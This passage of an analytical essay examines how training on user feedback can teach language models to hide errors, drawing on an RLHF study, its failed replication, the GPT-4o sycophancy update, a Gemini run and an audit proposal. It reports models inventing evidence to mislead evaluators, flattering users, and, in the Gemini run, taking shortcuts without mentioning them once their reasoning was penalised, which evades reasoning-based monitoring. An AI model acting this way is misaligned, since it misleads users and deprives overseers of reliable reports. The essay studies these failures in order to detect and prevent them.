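The people in the study therefore judged outputs only after training and didn't supply the training reward. They didn't know which model had written each output. Thirty-five people recruited through a freelancing site had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

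The trained models were barely more accurate than the originals, but people approved their outputs more often. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model, 9.4 with the second and 14.3 for programs. The last column below covers only the questions that both models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were mistaken, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
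|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People did worse than chance after the language model was trained with the first reward model. In the formula for interventions, $q$ hardly changed and $d$ fell sharply. People caught about 70% of the wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards.

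The evaluators weren't careless. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's (558 seconds against 540 for the original model's) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original's usually failed the first one. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's own tests and the trained model's only 26.8%, yet the evaluator's tests exposed errors only in the original's. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer separate functions, which made the logic hard to follow and forced evaluators to rely on tests.

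On the reading task, both models invented evidence. The original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and invented plausible statistics. The equivalent in a tenant's letter would be a plausible but invented citation, such as "30 days, as clause 12 requires."

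Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the true answers. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward, rather than PPO, caused the problem.

### A failed replication

The study's findings became less certain when other researchers examined its code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that they wanted to build on the experiment and noticed that their copy of the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

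The cause seemed to be missing text. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have identified it, there was almost nothing to reward except a persuasive argument.

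The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the whole passage, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompt but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore accounts for much of the difference, although accuracy didn't fall in that run, whereas it had fallen in their replication of the original experiment.

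Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That is true of many users, but it is a weaker defence of an experiment in which the model couldn't see the evidence either. Their paper had presented the setup as ordinary practice without mentioning the shortened passages.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions and ran no tests with people. They didn't measure whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing, so concealment could have increased alongside accuracy. For the programming task, they found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't retrain a model without these limits. The original finding that people accepted more of the trained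 models' mistakes still stands, but it is uncertain how often normal training would produce such models.

The critics accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. They distinguish training on user feedback from training on paid annotators' judgments, where the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. Carroll, one of the critics, was also one of the two lead researchers on the booking experiment.

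The two experiments suggest that a model learns to hide errors when it can raise its reward by changing how a failure looks but has little or no chance of avoiding the failure. The booking tool never worked, and most of the passages were missing the part the model needed. When Llama 3.1 could read the whole passage, the same kind of reward led to better answers. An assistant in ordinary use will sometimes have the information it needs and sometimes not. It can read the notice period if the tenant attaches the lease, but otherwise it can only guess or ask.

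### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case from a live product involved ratings by real users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI monitored early use for two days. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

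Besides the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the update included newer training data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The frank answer wins on the main reward alone. If the company adds the thumbs score at half weight, the frank answer gets $1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1.10$ and the flattering one gets $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.15$, so the flattering answer wins even though the main reward scores have not changed.

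OpenAI's A/B test looked good, but it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to increase. A model that earned thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people would do well both in training and in the test. OpenAI's tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

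OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality block a release, even if the new model did well in A/B tests. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. Volunteers' written opinions may reveal problems that thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts miss, but volunteers can enjoy flattery too, so being able to block a release despite good user metrics is the more useful change.

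OpenAI published no error rates, so it's harder to say which part of the intervention formula changed. An answer that endorses a bad plan is defective, so $q$ probably rose. The person who made the plan is also poorly placed to notice the defect, which suggests a lower $d$. Huang's figures on pushback are consistent with this. The update therefore pleased users without necessarily concealing anything, and training the model to draw fewer objections would have rewarded this behavior in much the same way as training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

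The episode partly supports Cursor's argument that real users expose reward hacking. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see from internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It had relied on the average ratings from a smaller test group, which had looked fine. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was also only one of several changes, so the incident can't show how much of the sycophancy it caused.

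### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A shortcut here is a form of reward hacking, such as satisfying a test without solving the problem behind it. The penalty therefore fell on evidence of shortcuts in the reasoning.

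Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not lead to a production model, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, so anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

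These figures allow a rough estimate of how many shortcuts the model took and how many it mentioned. Suppose it took 100 at the start, mentioning 89 and staying silent about 11. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end, mentioning about 80 and staying silent about 46. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. On this estimate, the 61% fall in vocabulary was mostly a change in how the model wrote. The estimate is rough because the 26% refers to features associated with hacking, not to confirmed cases.

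Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that set the reward had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The estimate suggests that $q$ rose slightly while $d$ fell sharply for anyone who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts. Dragan and Popa cite the penalised run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

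Penalizing a model when users intervene has the same weakness, because it also depends on what an observer can see. For example, a developer reading a coding agent's running commentary might press stop when the agent writes "I'll skip the failing test for now." Penalizing that output makes both the plan and the announcement less likely, but the agent can also avoid the penalty by skipping the test without saying so.

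Unlike most user corrections, Google's penalty fell directly on the text that revealed the shortcut, so the model had an unusually easy way to avoid it, which was to write less about the shortcut. A user's correction usually concerns the answer itself, and a model can often avoid it by getting the answer right. An automated penalty also applies the same test to every output, whereas wording that gets past one user may fail with another. However, Google could still check the solutions for signs of hacking after the model had stopped mentioning it, and a company that has only a log of interventions has no second check of this kind.

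### Real interventions and hidden errors

No published study seems to have trained a model on real users' stops, regenerations or edits and then measured how many errors those users missed. Williams and colleagues trained on repeated rounds of feedback from simulated users. Wen and colleagues tested real people and knew the right answers, but trained on substitutes for those people's judgments. OpenAI trained on real ratings but published no count of errors. Cursor has come closest on the training side, but neither Composer's reward hacks nor the failure of Meta's version 12 shows how many errors users missed.

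These studies therefore establish the direction of the risk better than its size. Training with simulated users, real evaluators or an automated penalty produced models whose failures were harder to see, because the reward favoured hiding them. The repeated reading experiment shows that a very similar method can also produce more correct answers when the model has what it needs for the task. A live assistant gets both requests it can handle and requests it can't, and nobody has published how that mixture affects the errors its users miss.

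## Filtering the signal and auditing answers nobody corrected

A company that trains on user reactions can guard against hidden errors before training by choosing which reactions to learn from. After training, it can check the new model's answers, including those no user objected to.

Filtering is already common. Nie and colleagues used Meta's user-behaviour classifiers to rank answers but not in reinforcement learning. Williams and colleagues vetoed harmful conversations, but their booking assistant switched tactics. Filters also make mistakes, which can add up when each round of training builds on the last. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp measured this accumulation over 127 simulated "lives" lasting from 14 days to a year.

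### Five ways to choose the lessons

Each life uses a very small language model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters or, in some later runs, 1.7 billion. Each day the model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to its attempts. A judge accepts some attempts as lessons, and the model trains on them at night, mainly through supervised fine-tuning.

Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 requests it never trained on, scoring it from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared four judges with no training.

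| Judge | How it decides | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Uses the shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | Knows which kind of reaction the simulated user chose, so it never misreads one | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Reviews its own attempt | 27.0 |
| The model and the user | Reviews its own attempt with the user's words in view | 23.1 |
| No training | – | 14.2 |

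The first judge serves as an upper bound. No real product has it, because it would need to know the right answer to every request.

The models that judged themselves started well, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but then declined. Of the five lives using the user's words that Kongsilp followed for a full year, three ended at 0, while a life trained on true outcomes ended at 61. Changing how the model stored what it had learned didn't prevent the decline. Between 17% and 47% of the lessons that self-judging models accepted came from failed attempts, which may explain the decline. These models could also retry failed tasks and train on the resulting preference pairs, while the model trained on true outcomes could not, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

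These scores mostly measure how often the model buys something, and in a life that "collapsed" it had almost stopped buying. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After 14 days of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before.

### A reader that can abstain

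The fifth judge is a separate small model that scores each attempt from the user's reaction. It sees the request, the user's words and what the user did next, but not the attempt itself. It gives a score of 100, 80, 20 or 0, or it abstains, in which case the shopping model learns nothing. Kongsilp froze this judge before each life began, so the shopping model couldn't change how the judge scored attempts. The shopping model could still influence the user's reaction by changing what the user saw.

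The first version of the reader did fairly well with users who reacted plainly to the result. Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, so that some gave up politely. One shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under 60 dollars, and the model bought nothing. The shopper left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me". The second version gave this attempt a score of 100, with 92% confidence.

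In three of the five lives, one to three such lessons on the first night were enough to drop scores to between 0 and 3 the next day, and the scores never recovered. The other two lives, which used the same reader, reached 55 and 57 by day 14.

The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict is good or bad. It treats sarcasm, silence, reluctant acceptance and thanks for the effort as unclear. On recorded reactions from the earlier lives, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups that the reader mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also reduced the share of real acceptances recognised from 70% to 59%.

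With this reader, four of the five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by the lives trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. The other four later declined too, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons came from failures, but they had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the lives trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, and suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

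Part of the scarcity was unnecessary. The third reader treated a user who moved on without comment as unclear, but Kongsilp had programmed the simulated users to do this only after purchases that were mostly or entirely right. By contrast, Cursor uses a language model to read developers' replies when it compares versions of the software around its agent, and Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* calls moving on to the next feature "a strong signal the agent did its job". The strength of that signal depends on how many developers look at the code before they move on.

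### Customers who could not see the result

Kongsilp's shoppers always knew what the model had bought, but the last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customer can't see. For example, a customer who asked to cancel all their flights thanked the agent warmly even though it hadn't completed the task.

The reader interpreted these customers' reactions correctly, since their thanks were sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. In the intervention formula, $d$ was close to zero for many of these failures, and no filter on reactions can recover information the user never had.

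Training on true outcomes also lowered the larger model's success rate, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often, and the model got better at those and worse at the rest. A company that trains its model only on the model's own successes could narrow it in the same way. With three lives per judge, the gap between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant.

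Across 97 of the 14-day lives in the shop, the larger the share of failures among a life's lessons, the lower its final score tended to be (a strong rank correlation, −0.81). Some of this is circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all the lives started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives that used a reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven finished with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it never learned anything.

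Kongsilp's figures are a poor guide to how fast a commercial model would deteriorate, because the models were tiny, all the users were simulated, and a single bad lesson could make up most of a night's training. Cursor's large batches would dilute one mistaken label, but not a consistent bias such as customers thanking the agent for failures.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

Kongsilp suggests that models could learn from what users do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the related idea of showing people the consequences of a model's advice before asking them to rate it.

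Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The assistant could see a table of three products' features, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer might want the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The customer's choice scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

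A customer who rates the assistant straight after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out. Let $w$ be the facts about the products, $c$ the customer's choice and $U(w,c)$ its value. In simplified form, the immediate rating reflects

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b(\cdot \mid y)}\big[U(w,c)\big],$$

where $b(\cdot \mid y)$ is what the customer believes after reading the assistant's answer $y$. The assistant can raise this value by making the customer too optimistic. A rating given after the outcome reflects

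$$V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\big[U(w,c)\big],$$

where $P$ doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The answer still matters, but only because it affects which product the customer buys. If the assistant falsely promises 8K resolution, $V_{\text{now}}$ may be close to 1 while $V_{\text{later}}$ is −1.

Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, the outcome and the rating. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the simulated customer learned only whether the chosen product met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and trained with both PPO and DPO. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings with PPO, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' actual score fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41,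 but the actual score was 0.18.

A study with 200 people then compared two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Each person questioned one of the assistants, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the assistant before and after learning the outcome. Buyers could then return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
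| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to a company that relies on immediate reactions. People liked the two assistants about equally, so neither thumbs ratings nor an A/B test of satisfaction would have shown that one was misleading customers.

The method took little money or computing time at this scale. Participants earned $1.10 each for about five minutes, or $220 in total before any fees. Fine-tuning took one or two days on a single graphics processor, though the 70-billion-parameter model needed four. Generating the comparisons took more than two days. The simulator can also be small. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, PPO training still produced a positive score of 0.12.

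Partial hindsight about a chosen product discourages lies about that product but leaves some room to conceal alternatives. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant said only a $950 model was suitable, although it could see another for $770. The customer bought the $950 model and learned that it did have adjustable racks, which gave no reason to lower the rating.

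Consequences are harder to simulate outside a shop. In a shop, a simulator can check a product table to see whether a television has 8K resolution. A simulator that can see the lease could also predict that the tenant's landlord will reject 30 days' notice. But it could predict that a piece of code will leak data in six months only by finding the security hole, and a model that can do that could review the code directly.

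### Waiting to see whether an edit survives

Coding products can observe one real consequence of an agent's work, whether the code stays. Heule and Katz describe Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the developer's code after fixed intervals. Unlike a simulated outcome, this measure can reflect problems that nobody predicted, such as a conflict with another part of the project.

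How long to wait is less obvious. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), an analysis of 53,600 edits, developers abandoned 31% of accepted completions within 15 minutes, and the number of edits dropped steeply after that. In a smaller study of development projects, *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), committed code stayed unchanged for about 15 days on average, and participants eventually changed 74% of it. A company could collect the quick rejections within Cursor's five-hour cycle, but it would have replaced its model dozens of times before the slower changes arrived, so using them as rewards would mean training on badly outdated data.

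A change doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake either. In the analysis of 53,600 edits, 56% altered what the code did, for example by adding a method, and only 14% improved its quality. Even whether agents' code lasts as long as people's depends on the assumptions used in the analysis. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines and repeated the comparison under different assumptions. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, was changed sooner than human code. Only three did when they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together.

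Survival is even weaker evidence about ordinary writing, where a letter with the wrong notice period would almost certainly survive unedited. According to *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), writers kept 92.8% of the AI text they inserted, while programmers kept 13.7% of accepted code completions intact. The study suggests that code, unlike prose, fails visibly when someone runs it, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

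Developers may also be checking code less. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* reports that the share of Cursor's developers who let agents commit code without a manual check rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. If nobody has looked at the code, a lack of edits is weak evidence that it works.

Hindsight simulation can reveal an error on the day the model makes it, but only if the simulator can predict the consequences. Tracking whether an answer survives requires no prediction, but it takes longer and misses errors that nobody finds. A company can't learn from either method how many errors remain in the answers that users accepted.

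### How many failures leave no trace

Estimating that number requires examining the accepted answers. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 WildChat conversations and found a failure in 63% of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of the failures, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. The rest were mixed.

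The 79% figure overstates how often users miss a failure. Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user sent nothing after the answer that could have included a complaint. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Some users also probably noticed the problem and left. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the same requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which isn't surprising because no user saw these answers.

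The share also varies with users' skill at using AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) puts it at 85.6% for the least skilled users and 22.1% for the most skilled. An influx of beginners could therefore lower the rate of complaints, just as it can lower the rate of stops.

Surveys can't replace measurements of whether users check AI output. Many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, said that they check it. Tests with planted errors are less reassuring. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 test in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13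 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately. Three quarters of the participants had judged the drafts safe. In a log of their edits, many of the faulty drafts would have appeared to need no correction.

### An audit of each checkpoint

An audit could combine these methods to separate improvements in a model's work from its avoidance of user interventions. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for a model trained on user interventions, so the design below is a proposal.

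The company would first assign similar requests at random to the old model and each new checkpoint, so that a change in users or tasks can't explain the results.

1. Informed reviewers check a random sample of the answers that users left alone, and a smaller sample of those that drew an intervention. They need more than the user had, such as the lease, a full set of tests or more time, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed many errors even when they were trying to find them.
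2. Testers who have agreed to take part use each checkpoint on tasks with planted errors, and the company counts how many they correct.
3. The company counts refusals, clarifying questions and tasks that the model left undone, and reviewers judge which of the questions were necessary. Similar monitoring exposed Composer's needless questions.

A better way to plant an error than inserting the same wrong sentence into every answer is to give the model a lease that says 30 days and the tester one that says 60. Each checkpoint then presents the error in its own style, so the test doesn't hide differences in how convincingly they write. The set should include omissions and reversed claims as well as wrong numbers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues created errors of all these kinds and had a model rate how hard each would be for a general reader to spot.

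A model can't try to hide an error it hasn't detected, so the audit also needs tasks in which the model can detect its failure, such as a booking task where the tool returns an error. The company would count how often the model reports the failure in these tasks. Asking testers afterwards which errors they had noticed would separate those they missed ($d$) from those they saw but let pass ($a$).

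Suppose a company compares its old model with two new checkpoints, B and C, on 10,000 requests each. All the numbers are invented.

| Count | Old model | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests not attempted | 500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Answers with an intervention | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Defective, of 200 of these reviewed | 150 | 134 | 150 |
| Answers left alone | 7,500 | 8,300 | 7,500 |
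| Defective, of 500 of these reviewed | 40 | 20 | 75 |
| Planted errors corrected, of 200 | 140 | 138 | 90 |

Both new checkpoints reduced interventions by 40%, so a dashboard that showed only that figure would rate them equally.

We can use the reviews to distinguish between them. For the old model, 150 of 200 reviewed interventions concerned a real defect, which implies about 1,500 among all 2,000. Reviewers also found defects in 8% of the answers users left alone, which implies about 600 more. The old model therefore made about 2,100 defective answers in 9,500 attempts, or 22%, and users caught 71% of them.

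By the same calculation, B gave about 1,136 defective answers, a rate of 12%, and users still caught 71% of them. Its users intervened less because there was less to correct. C gave about 2,025 defective answers in only 8,700 attempts, so its defect rate rose slightly to 23%, but users caught just 44% of them. The number of uncorrected defective answers nearly doubled, from 600 with the old model to 1,125 with C. C also left 800 more requests unattempted. The planted errors show a similar drop in corrections, from 70% with the old model to 45% with C.

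Samples of this size can detect large changes like these, since the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points for the 8% estimate and about 3.1 for C's 15%. The samples are too small to reliably catch rare, serious errors. If one in 2,000 accepted answers contained a dangerous mistake, a sample of 500 would have only a 22% chance of including one. Medical, legal and security tasks would need their own, larger samples.

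At ten minutes per answer, reviewing 700 answers takes about 117 hours. That is practical for a model that a company releases every few months, but not for one that changes every five hours. Cursor could have people audit one checkpoint a week and use AI reviewers for the others.

AI reviewers need testing too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. If a reviewer that catches 71% of defects found 40 in a sample, the true number would be closer to 56, assuming no false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

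The company would also have to keep the audit results out of the reward. If it trained the next checkpoint on the reviewers' verdicts, the model could learn to write answers that convince reviewers, and the audit would begin to miss the same errors that users miss. The company could still use the results to block a release, but repeatedly picking the checkpoint that does best in the audit would gradually have the same effect. Using fresh tasks and new planted errors in each round would slow that effect.
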